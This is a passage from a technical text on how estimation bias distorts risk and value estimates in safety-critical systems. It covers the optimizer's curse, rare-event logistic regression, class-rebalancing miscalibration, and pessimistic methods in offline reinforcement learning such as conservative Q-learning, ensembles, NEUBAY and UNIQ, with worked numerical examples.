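The same thing happens when people choose between projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and pointed out that decision makers who follow unbiased analyses should still expect disappointment. A simulation error made some of their figures wrong, which they fixed in *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With three equally good options and a standard error of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, even though the decision maker then picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, which made the effect seem to fade much faster than it does.

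Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian adjustment, which uses knowledge of how true values usually vary to move each estimate towards the average. If route costs average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, an estimate of 10 becomes 15.

More data reduces the bias, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound for a simple problem in which one decision leads to a choice among k actions with equal average rewards. If the system has tried each action N times and single rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the value of the first decision is too high by at least

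γσ√(ln k) / √(N × π × ln 2)

where π is 3.14. With σ = 5, ten actions, 100 trials of each and γ = 0.99, the bias is at least 0.51. Halving the bound takes four times as many trials. Going from 10 actions to 100 raises it by about 40 percent.

Döring and colleagues also explain why this bias can mislead a system, although a uniform bias would not change its choices. Suppose turning left leads to two actions worth 0.1 each, which the system has tried often enough to estimate with a standard error of 0.1. Turning right leads to ten actions worth −0.5 each, estimated with a standard error of 1. The best action will appear to be worth about 0.16 on the left and about 1.04 on the right. The system turns right because its estimates there are less certain. In a safety-critical setting, selecting the highest estimate therefore draws a system towards situations it has rarely met.

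Standard remedies for overestimation can cause underestimation instead. *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, uses one to pick the best action and takes that action's value from the other. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary Q-learning in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, using a problem in which every action had an average reward of zero and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimated value was above zero and double Q-learning's was below it, and both errors grew as the number of actions rose from 20 to 80. An engineer who knows only that a system "uses Q-learning" therefore cannot tell whether it overestimates or underestimates.

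Developers can also introduce selection bias when they choose which version of a system to deploy. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a driving policy, each with a true collision rate of 2 percent, and tests each in 1,000 runs. The lowest measured rate will be about 1.3 percent on average. If the team deploys that version and reports that rate, it understates the risk by about a third. The team can remove this bias by estimating the rate from a fresh set of runs of the chosen version.

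### Learning from very few hazards

If a hazard occurs once in 1,000 cases, about 61 percent of teams that test 500 cases will see none and estimate a rate of zero, while the rest will estimate a rate that is too high. These estimates are correct on average, but any one team is more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. Extreme losses are harder still to estimate. The largest of 100 recorded losses is smaller than the true one-in-1,000 loss about 90 percent of the time, so a team that takes its worst recorded loss as the worst plausible one will usually be too optimistic.

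Models fitted to few hazards can also underestimate risk. *Logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted features of a case plus a constant and converts the total, called the *log-odds* or ln(p / (1 − p)), into a probability p. King and Zeng (2001) concluded in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that the method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. The data they studied included 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war.

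They give two reasons. First, a handful of events gives little information about the mildest conditions under which an event can occur. Suppose collisions can happen at any speed above 40 km/h, but the five in the data happened between 60 and 90. The many safe trips show clearly which speeds are usually safe, but the data include no collisions from the low end of the range, so the model will place the boundary between safe and dangerous speeds too high. Second, the usual calculation treats the fitted weights as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the weights would raise small probabilities more often than lower them, because probabilities can't fall below zero.

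For a model with one feature whose weight is known, King and Zeng approximate the error in the constant as

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

where n is the number of cases and π is now the share that are events. With 5 events in 1,000 cases, this is about −0.1, which makes the odds roughly 10 percent too low. With 500 events in 100,000 cases, the share is the same but the error is only −0.001. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point about what matters: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 in 100,000 are not. Models with many features need more events than this simple formula suggests.

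King and Zeng recommend a correction that raises small probabilities, but Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) show in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* why a designer should not apply it automatically. Ordinary logistic regression always gives an average predicted probability equal to the event rate in its training data, so it cannot underestimate every case. In simulations with ten features, King and Zeng's preferred correction overstated the event rate by up to 38.8 percent. King and Zeng accepted some bias in exchange for smaller overall errors, but Puhr and colleagues found that the correction had both the most bias and the largest overall errors in almost all settings.

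The two findings are consistent when the cases are split by risk. In small samples, ordinary logistic regression tends to make low probabilities too low and high ones too high. In one set of simulations with 500 cases and a 5 percent event rate, this distortion was severe even though the average error was essentially zero. When hazards are rare, most cases are in the low range, where King and Zeng's warning holds. For the cases that look most dangerous, the estimates may well be too high already.

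### Rebalancing the training data

Engineers who worry that a model will ignore a rare hazard often train it on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases. To balance the data, they can discard harmless cases (*undersampling*), duplicate hazardous ones (*oversampling*), or use a technique called SMOTE to create artificial hazardous cases that fall between real ones. Elkan's analysis implies that balancing the data will inflate the estimated risk.

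van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured by how much. They simulated 24 scenarios with different numbers of cases and features and event rates of 1, 10 or 30 percent. In each, they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regression with and without rebalancing, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. They summarised the bias with the *calibration intercept*, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high.

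Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With rebalancing, they were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30 percent, −2.1 or lower at 10 percent and −4.5 or lower at 1 percent. An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds are 90 times too high, so a case with a true risk of 1 percent receives an estimate of about 48 percent.

Rebalancing did not make the models better at telling hazardous cases from harmless ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20 percent of whom had a malignant tumour. The ordinary and rebalanced models ranked patients about equally well. With a threshold of 50 percent, the ordinary model detected 31 percent of the malignant tumours. Rebalancing raised that share to around 70 percent, but so did lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 19 percent, which left its probabilities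 unchanged. At thresholds of 30 percent or more, using a rebalanced model to select patients for treatment was worse than treating nobody, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

The simulations covered only logistic regression, but Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found similar effects in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model, including neural networks. For undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling moved one model's calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.42 while its ability to rank patients stayed the same. In patients with sepsis, rebalancing produced an intercept of about +2.5, meaning that predictions were too low, but the predicted outcome appears to have been survival, which occurred in 93 percent of cases. Rebalancing raises the predicted probability of the rarer outcome and lowers that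 of the more common one, so the model still overestimated the risk of death.

Models trained on the original data can also be miscalibrated. Andersen and colleagues' model of death from heart disease in people with prediabetes had an intercept of −3.30 before any rebalancing.

How easily a team can undo the damage depends on the method. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected the average estimate in nearly all scenarios by refitting only the model's constant term on the original data. That does not repair estimates that have also become too extreme, as often happened with SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of models that combine many decision trees, tested the formula that converts probabilities back to the true base rate and found that, after SMOTE, it slightly increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, from 0.090 to 0.096. SMOTE's artificial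 cases break the formula's assumption that only the share of hazards has changed. Using held-out data to fit a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies cut the gap to 0.026.

A team that buys or inherits a model may struggle to find out whether this happened. Even published studies don't always describe their data fully. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of papers on the technique, 195 of 1,756 dataset entries lacked enough information to tell how the data was obtained. The first thing to ask a supplier is what share of the training cases were hazardous.

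### Overconfident models

Training can push a model's probabilities too close to 0 or 1, because the usual penalty, −ln(p) for the outcome that occurred, keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of answers it already gets right. If a network classifies every training case correctly, raising its confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers the penalty on those cases. But if it gets 2 percent of new cases wrong, the same change raises the average penalty on new cases from 0.10 to 0.14, and this increase does not show up in the training data.

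The *calibration slope* is the factor by which predicted log-odds must be multiplied, once a constant has been refitted, to match the outcomes. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If a model has a slope of 0.5 and its predictions are correct at 1 percent, an estimate of 0.1 percent corresponds to a true risk of about 0.3 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent to about 3 percent. A system that intervenes above 0.2 percent would fail to act in the first case when it should.

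Of the 15 models that Andersen and colleagues trained without rebalancing, 11 had slopes below 1. Six of those slopes were between 0.96 and 0.99, too close to 1 to matter much in practice. A conventional neural network for diabetes had a slope of 0.91, and TabPFN, a recent network pretrained for tables of data, had 0.96. The worst slope, 0.11, came from a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, despite a dataset of more than 3.6 million measurements. Four models had slopes above 1, so their estimates were too moderate. A designer should therefore measure a model's overconfidence rather than infer it from the model's type or the size of its dataset.

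### Records in which treatment prevented the harm

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20 percent risk of a dangerous clot if nobody treats them. Doctors recognise the danger and give 800 of them a drug that prevents three quarters of clots. The records will show about 40 clots among the 800 treated patients and 40 among the other 200, or 8 percent overall. A model that does not account for treatment will learn that such patients have a risk of 8 percent. If a hospital then uses the model to withhold the drug from everyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent, these patients' risk goes back up to 20 percent.

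This error is optimistic, and it is largest for the cases people already recognise as dangerous, because those are the ones they treat. Driving data have the same problem when a safety driver brakes before a collision. Testing on held-out records will not reveal the error, because treatment lowered the observed rate there too, so the model will look perfectly calibrated at 8 percent.

The 8 percent correctly estimates how often such patients have clots under current care, but a hospital deciding whom to treat needs the risk without treatment. Adding treatment as an input to the model and having it predict the untreated risk helps only if the records show why doctors treated some patients and not others. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that choices in observational data are often correlated with unrecorded factors that affect the outcome. If doctors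 treated the patients who looked frailest and nobody recorded frailty, the untreated patients would be healthier than average, and the model would still underestimate the risk.

Better evidence comes from cases where treatment was assigned at random, as in a randomised trial, or from simulations of what would have happened without the intervention. For example, a self-driving team can simulate each moment when the safety driver took over and let the software continue. Where neither is possible, the team can count every intervention as a hazard, but this overestimates risk because some interventions were unnecessary.

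Missing outcomes can also make a population's risk look higher than it is. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian data included only women who had surgery, because doctors examined the removed tissue to establish whether a tumour was malignant. If surgeons mostly operate on suspicious tumours, the 20 percent malignancy rate overstates the rate among all women with ovarian tumours.

### Measuring the bias before deployment

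These causes push in different directions and often occur together, so a designer can't work out the net bias from a description of the system. The designer has to measure it by comparing estimates with outcomes.

To check a value or cost estimate, the engineer freezes the policy, starts it from a sample of states and records the estimate for the action it takes in each. The engineer then lets the policy run, adds up the discounted rewards or costs that follow, subtracts each total from its estimate and averages the differences. Suppose that over 200 independent runs the estimated cost averages 18, the observed cost averages 21, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The bias is −3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4.4 to −1.6, so the estimator errs optimistically by predicting costs that are too low.

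The observed total must use the same policy and discount factor as the estimate, and the runs must be long enough. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 100 steps leaves out 37 percent of the total weight, while stopping after 500 leaves out less than 1 percent. Runs that are too short make the observed total too low and can hide an optimistic error. Repeating the test with randomly chosen actions is also useful. If the estimates are accurate for those actions but too low for the ones the policy prefers, selection is the likely cause.

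This test is needed even when the training error is low, because training compares each estimate with a target that contains another estimate, and the two can agree while both are wrong. Suppose a model values a state at 100 when the true value is 0, and values the state before it at 99. With γ = 0.99 and no reward in between, the training error for that step is zero. Rawat gives an engine-replacement example in which this error is zero but the values are far off.

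Any comparison of a classifier's predicted hazards with observed hazards must use new data, because Puhr and colleagues' result implies that ordinary logistic regression will always pass this test on its own training data.

Even on new data, opposite errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose a vehicle's estimator has these results in dry and icy conditions.

| Conditions | Cases | Average predicted risk | Predicted hazards | Observed hazards |
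|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 90 |
| Icy | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.4% | 240 | 240 |

The model overstates the risk by a factor of 2 on dry roads and understates it by a factor of 2.5 on ice. Adding a margin to every estimate would cause more unnecessary braking on dry roads and might still be too small on ice.

So the engineer should repeat each comparison in the high-danger region, and define that region by conditions that someone can identify in advance and without the model, such as ice, high speed or a previous bleed. Selecting the cases that turned out badly would make even a perfect estimator look optimistic, because a correct estimate of 10 percent would be compared with an event rate of 100 percent. Selecting the cases with the highest estimates would fairly test whether those estimates are too high, but it would leave out hazards to which the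 model gave low estimates.

It is hard to tell which way an estimator errs in the dangerous region because that region usually has the fewest cases. If a model predicts 10 hazards there and 5 occur, chance alone would produce a result that low about 7 percent of the time, so the engineer can't conclude much. With 100 predicted and 50 observed, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In simulation, the engineer can start as many runs as needed in dangerous states. For recorded data, King and Zeng recommend using every known event and two to five times as many randomly chosen cases without one. From a log with 100 incidents and 100,000 harmless trips, the engineer might examine all the incidents and 500 of the trips. Each of those trips must then count 200 times when the engineer compares predicted with observed rates, or the hazard will look far more common than it is.

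## Lowering value estimates when learning from fixed data

Some systems have to learn without experimenting because a bad trial could injure someone. In *offline reinforcement learning*, engineers train a policy on existing records, such as treatment histories or driving logs, and the policy takes no actions until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) presents this as an answer for settings such as clinical trials, where patients are part of the environment and nobody can simulate them accurately.

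Training this way tends to make value estimates too optimistic, and a designer can expect this before measuring anything.

### Why the errors last

The update target for a recorded step is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state. If the records contain few or no examples of a′ in that state, the model has to extrapolate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which favours unfamiliar actions whose estimated values are far too high. A system that could experiment would try such an action, receive less reward than predicted and lower the estimate, but learning from a fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction. The error also enters the targets for earlier states, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in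 *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive how it builds up from one update to the next.

Even a simple average of recorded rewards has this problem. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a single choice between actions, some recorded more often than others. Choosing the action with the highest average again favours those whose averages are least certain. Jin, Yang and Wang call this *spurious correlation* because the same data determine both the errors and the choice.

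Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard in three ways, and the reward from a single crossing has a standard deviation of 10. The average recorded reward for each way has a standard error of 10/√n, where n is the number of recorded trials of that way.

| Crossing | Trials | True value | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate minus 2 standard errors | Estimate minus 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
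| A | 400 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 3 | −7 |

Without a penalty, the robot picks C, which has an estimated value of 13 but a true value of 4. With a penalty of two standard errors, it picks B, the best crossing. With a penalty of four, it picks A, which is worse than B but has been tried more often. The robot picks B for any penalty between about 0.8 and 3.4 standard errors.

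C's estimate is unusually high in this dataset, but if someone collected the data many times over, C would look better than B about 12 percent of the time. With ten crossings like C, each with little data, at least one would look better than B about 70 percent of the time. A penalty of two standard errors cuts the 12 percent for C alone to about 0.3 percent.

The penalty can also rule out a good action. If C were really worth 16, the robot would still reject it in about 65 percent of datasets and would never learn that this was a mistake.

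### Subtracting a penalty at every step

For a sequence of decisions, Jin and colleagues propose *pessimistic value iteration*. They assume a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h, it does the following:

1. It uses the data to estimate, for each state s and action a, the reward plus the value of the next state.
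2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger where the data are thinner.
3. It limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that can still remain.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state and uses that result as the state's value at step h − 1.

Leaving out the limits, the update is

Q(s, a) = estimated (r + V(s′)) − Γ(s, a)

Suppose the last step has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.2, so its value is 0.7. If the step before has an estimated reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, its value is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.1, whereas without penalties it would be 1.4. Penalties add up along the path, so small penalties at each step can add up to a large one over a long task.

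Systems that can still experiment often add a similar term to their value estimates, so that they try uncertain actions and learn about them. Jin and colleagues subtract the term because a system limited to fixed data cannot try actions to learn more about them.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires penalties large enough that, with a high probability the designer chooses, no estimate in the first step of the algorithm is wrong by more than its penalty, for any state, action or time. When this holds, the resulting values are never too optimistic. Jin and colleagues prove that the policy's expected reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, so large penalties elsewhere do not weaken the guarantee.

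The yard example shows why. Suppose every estimate is within two standard errors of the truth. B is worth 10 and its estimate is at least 8, so its score is at least 6 after subtracting the penalty of 2. The robot picks the crossing with the highest score, and that crossing's true value is at least as high as its score. The robot therefore gets at least 6, however few trials of C the records contain. The same argument works for any other crossing with a small standard error, so the robot's choice is not much worse than any option that the data cover well.

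Covering every state and action at once makes the penalty large. A simple formula makes it proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of records of the action. This allows for the greatest possible spread in the remaining reward. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and replaces H with the estimated standard deviation. With 100 steps, 25 records and a standard deviation of 5, the penalty falls from 20 to 1, ignoring constants. But if a rare hazard is missing from those 25 records, the estimated standard deviation won't reflect it. Such bounds normally include a second term, proportional to H/n, to guard against this, and a designer should not drop it to improve the average score.

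### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

It is hard to find a trustworthy penalty for a neural network, because few states ever occur twice and there is nothing to count. *Conservative Q-learning*, the method of Kumar and colleagues, does without an uncertainty estimate and changes the training loss instead:

loss = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − update target)²

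The last part is the usual fit to the update target. The first part lowers the values of actions the policy takes and raises the values of actions in the records. These two effects cancel where the policy acts as the records do. A common version replaces the first average with ln Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth form of the maximum, so training lowers the values of whichever actions currently have the highest estimates.

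For a model that can represent any set of values, the minimum of this loss is at

Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) is how often the records contain it there. Suppose the policy takes two actions equally often, while the records contain the first 5 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. With α = 1, the first action's value falls 9 below its target and the second rises 0.47 above its target. The average over the policy's actions falls by about 4.3.

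Kumar and colleagues therefore prove only that, with a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value in each recorded state is not too high. The estimate for a single action can still be too high. The guarantee is enough for comparing policies, but an engineer who checks single actions against a safety threshold could get an optimistic error, and it would be for the actions most common in the data. Removing the second average from the loss extends the guarantee to every action but makes all the estimates lower. In the example, the two values would fall by 10 and 0.53.

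The formula depends on proportions, so an action that makes up 5 of 100 records gets the same penalty as one that makes up 5,000 of 100,000. The α needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but practitioners have to lower it themselves. In experiments, conservative Q-learning often learned policies that scored two to five times as high as those of earlier methods.

### Taking a low estimate from an ensemble

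A designer can also train several value models and use either their average estimate minus k standard deviations or their smallest estimate. The smallest estimate becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, which is the earlier selection effect in reverse. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the smallest estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low with two models and 1.54 with ten. Enlarging the ensemble to get a steadier estimate therefore also increases the margin.

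Zhang and colleagues use the smaller of two models' value estimates, which equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. Fujimoto and colleagues also use the smaller estimate for systems that learn from trials. Before computing the update target, Zhang and colleagues shift each action slightly in the direction that raises this estimate, which keeps the target away from actions on which the two models disagree.

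Ensembles can fail here because of how engineers train the members. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) compare two training methods in *Why So Pessimistic?*. With *independent targets*, each member computes its update target from its own estimate of the next state. With *shared targets*, every member trains towards a single low estimate taken from the whole group. They found most earlier methods used shared targets.

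Sharing targets removes disagreement that the system needs. Ignoring rewards and discounting, suppose two members value the next state at 80 and 120. With independent targets, they learn 80 and 120 for the current state, so they still disagree. With shared targets and a penalty of one standard deviation, both learn 80. The current state's value then looks certain, even though it depends entirely on the next state's value, which the members disagree about.

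Shared targets can even make the penalty negative, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate. This can happen because training a neural network on a value in one place also changes its values elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose an estimate depends on disagreement in two places, with weights of 1 and −0.8 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Shared targets combine the standard deviations directly, giving a penalty of 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Independent targets combine each member's errors first and then measure the spread across members, which can't be negative. If the errors in the two places are unrelated, that spread is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9.

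Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for very wide neural networks and then simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear models. They discarded the runs in which learning could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the supposedly pessimistic estimate was higher than the estimate without any penalty. They built the datasets to expose the problem, so this count does not indicate how often it occurs in practice. Their own method, which uses independent targets and separate networks, did much better than earlier methods on hard maze tasks. Ensembles that approximate separate networks with less computation did not perform as well on those tasks.

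Independent targets ensure that the low estimate is below the ensemble's own average, but they cannot correct a mistake that all the members share.

### What the data must cover

Theorists describe the quality of a dataset by its coverage. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines coverage as the ratio of how often a policy reaches a state and takes a given action there to how often that combination appears in the data. If the combination occurs 20 percent of the time under the policy and 2 percent of the time in the data, the ratio is 10. *Single-policy coverage* means the ratio stays below some limit for one policy, usually the best one. *All-policy coverage* requires this for every possible policy, which is rarely realistic. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position can be reached by some way of playing.

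A pessimistic system needs good data only on the situations and actions that a good policy leads to. A system that treats all its estimates as equally reliable also needs good data on bad actions, because otherwise one of them may get a high value estimate by chance. Doctors and drivers mostly avoid actions they know to be dangerous, so their records contain few examples of them. This makes pessimism a big advantage when learning from such records.

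Coverage alone is not enough, though. Che lists combinations of assumptions under which a learner can or cannot succeed with a reasonable amount of data. In Jin and colleagues' guarantee for large problems, single-policy coverage suffices because they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the designer knows only that the model can represent the values of one good policy, there are problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently, even when the data cover that policy. The difficulty is that the model must also be able to represent the update target at every stage of training, which someone using an ordinary neural network can rarely check.

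Steier (2025) concludes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when coverage is poor, a guarantee can be so loose that it is worthless, and the team should hold back the policy until it has more data. Pessimism does not make a policy learned from such a dataset safe, because if the records contain only bad options, the system will pick a bad option whose value it can estimate accurately.

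### Why the worst case does not settle the matter

Jin and colleagues show that, in linear problems, no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case. It is tempting to conclude that pessimism is the best rule for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that the worst case does not single it out. They study a single choice among k actions, where action i has n_i recorded trials, and score each action by

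average reward + a/√n_i

The rule is pessimistic when *a* is negative, neutral when *a* is zero, and optimistic when *a* is positive. If *a* is within a certain range, all three versions are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

The action with the fewest trials determines the worst case. A pessimistic rule tends to reject that action even if it is the best one, while an optimistic rule tends to choose it even if it is bad. We cannot tell from the records whether the action is good or bad, so each rule does badly in some situation. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result in every situation. For any rule, there are situations in which another reasonable rule's loss is smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

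Two of their other results favour pessimism. It does well if the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, whereas optimism needs thorough data on all the actions that are worse than some good one. If the data thoroughly cover a randomly chosen half of ten actions, the theoretical limit on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one in at least 99.6 percent of cases. With two actions and good data on one of them, this figure is only 50 percent. In simulations that measured actual losses, the pessimistic rule was also the best of the three in a share of cases that approached 100 percent as the number of actions grew.

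The other result measures each loss relative to how hard it is to predict the best action's value. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. The standard favours pessimism by design, because large losses count for less when the data contain little information about the best action.

Whether these results apply to a particular system depends on who produced its records. Logs from competent drivers will contain plenty of good actions, but those from a poor controller, or from people who all avoided a useful treatment, may not.

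Safety engineers have a further reason for pessimism, which is that trying something new can risk a much larger loss than the possible gain. Xiao and colleagues' analysis leaves this out because it lets the unknown action be much better or much worse than the others. In driving, a familiar manoeuvre that gets the car through a junction safely leaves little room for improvement, while an unfamiliar one could end in a collision.

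### Averaging over plausible models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge to pessimism. Its system, NEUBAY, searches for the policy with the highest average return across many models of the world that fit the data, with no penalty for uncertainty. Nichols and Zeckhauser would average over possible cancer risks in much the same way.

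An example with two slot-machine arms illustrates the idea. The first pays out half the time, and every record in the dataset comes from that arm. When an ensemble is trained on these records, its members' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. If the penalty for this disagreement is strong enough, a system always plays the first arm. NEUBAY's policy has a memory, so during use it can try the second arm and then settle on the better one.

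Suppose the policy spends 10 of 100 plays on the second arm before deciding. If that arm pays out 90 percent of the time, the policy wins about 90 times, against 50 for the system that never tries it. If the arm pays out 10 percent of the time, the policy wins about 46 times instead of 50. Ni and colleagues also found a small loss when the unknown arm was worse and a large gain when it was better.

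On realistic tasks, removing the penalty brings the optimistic errors back, and NEUBAY limits them in another way. It trains 100 models that predict the next state and reward, and simulates long sequences of steps with one model at a time. For a simulation of H steps, the update target consists of H simulated rewards plus γ^H times a value estimate. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 95 percent after 5 steps but only about 8 percent after 256, so its errors matter much less. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust its models, because it stops a simulation when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues made the simulations stop much earlier, value estimates became far too high and scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets.

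NEUBAY's results on 33 datasets of simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a maze depended heavily on the data. It set new best average scores on 7 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. Penalised methods still had the highest average in each of the four groups of tasks, for example 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 in the largest group.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
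|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random actions | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. In the largest group of tasks, small penalties barely changed the average score, but the largest penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect on individual tasks varied much more. A suitable penalty raised the score for a hopping robot trained on medium-quality data from 54.2 to 105.8, but every penalty they tried made the results worse in the mazes. So neither using a fixed penalty nor omitting it is a safe default.

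Averaging several models' value estimates can steer a system away from a disaster, but only if at least one model predicts it. Suppose a known manoeuvre is worth 8, and five models value an unfamiliar one at 9, 9, 9, 9 and −100. The average is −12.8, so the system avoids the unfamiliar manoeuvre. If the records contain no crash, however, the models may give 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The average is then 9, and the system tries the unfamiliar one. Subtracting a penalty of two standard deviations would lower the 9 to about 6.2, which is below 8, so the system would keep to the known manoeuvre even though no model predicted a crash. As with Finkel's argument about omitted hazards, though, nothing ensures that the size of the penalty matches the hazard.

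### What average return leaves out

NEUBAY's advantage in the slot-machine example comes from experimenting during use. Such experiments lose only a few plays on a slot machine, but with a patient or a vehicle they may injure someone, and the reason for learning from records was to avoid them. Ni and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use and suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical ones.

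The benchmark scores do not measure how safe these methods are. They are averages of total reward, and a high average can hide rare failures. A policy that scores 100 in 95 percent of runs and 0 in the rest averages 95, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 90 in every run. A collision also has no effect on the score unless the designers included it in the reward. Later methods use offline cost critics to estimate such harms separately.

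Results can also differ widely between training runs of the same method. On one walking task, NEUBAY raised the best average from 95.5 to 106.4, but its standard deviation was 23.0, compared with 0.4 for the previous best method. A team that deploys one trained policy could easily get a worse one than the older method would have produced. A good score also doesn't show that the value estimates are accurate enough to compare with a safety limit, since a policy can act well on values that are all much too high.

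The scores also depend on tests that may be unavailable in practice, a limitation that applies to pessimistic methods too. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment. A hospital that learns from records because it cannot experiment cannot run these tests. It could instead estimate a new policy's performance by reweighting the recorded cases according to how likely that policy would have been to produce them. Jiang and Xie show why this often fails for long tasks. If the recorded policy chose between two actions at random and the new policy always takes the same one, only about one record in a million will match the new policy for 20 steps.

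### Fitting the penalty to the data

One penalty does not suit every dataset, so some researchers let the data determine it. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) starts from an earlier method, IQL, which learns only from recorded actions and so never has to value unseen ones. IQL estimates the value of a state as a weighted average of the values of the actions recorded there, with the weights controlled by a setting τ. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 the estimate becomes more optimistic, approaching the value of the best recorded action. UNIQ chooses τ separately for each state instead of using the same value everywhere, as IQL does.

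To set τ in each state, UNIQ holds out part of the data and measures how far each state's estimated value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It takes a high percentile of these differences, a technique from conformal prediction, and divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by that percentile. A ratio well above 1 moves τ towards its lowest setting, and a ratio well below 1 moves it towards its highest. UNIQ also subtracts κ standard deviations from the value in the update target.

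Over nine simulated walking and running tasks, UNIQ scored 85.2 on average, compared with 81.6 for IQL, and it beat IQL on every task. EDAC, which uses a large ensemble, scored 92.9, though Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory. UNIQ therefore improves on a method with a fixed setting while using few extra resources, but a larger ensemble still gives better policies.

With UNIQ, the designer still has to choose a penalty by setting κ for each task. On a walking task, UNIQ scored 77.4 with κ = 1 and 82.5 with κ = 0. On a hopping task whose data came from many stages of another policy's training, it scored 13.7 and 58.1. Of the fixed values that Upadhyay tried on four tasks, zero gave the highest average score, 57.7, and choosing κ separately for each task raised the average only to 59.4. The exact differences deserve little weight, because these comparisons used a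 single training run each. The full system scored 59.3 on the hopping task in these comparisons, but averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main results.

Like the training error, the error on held-out records measures only whether the values of successive states agree with each other, not whether they are correct. The held-out records also come from the same source as the training data, so they contain few of the unfamiliar states that a new policy might reach. In those states UNIQ relies on disagreement within the ensemble, so it would become less cautious if all the members made the same mistake.

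## Using minimums and clipping while the system is still learning

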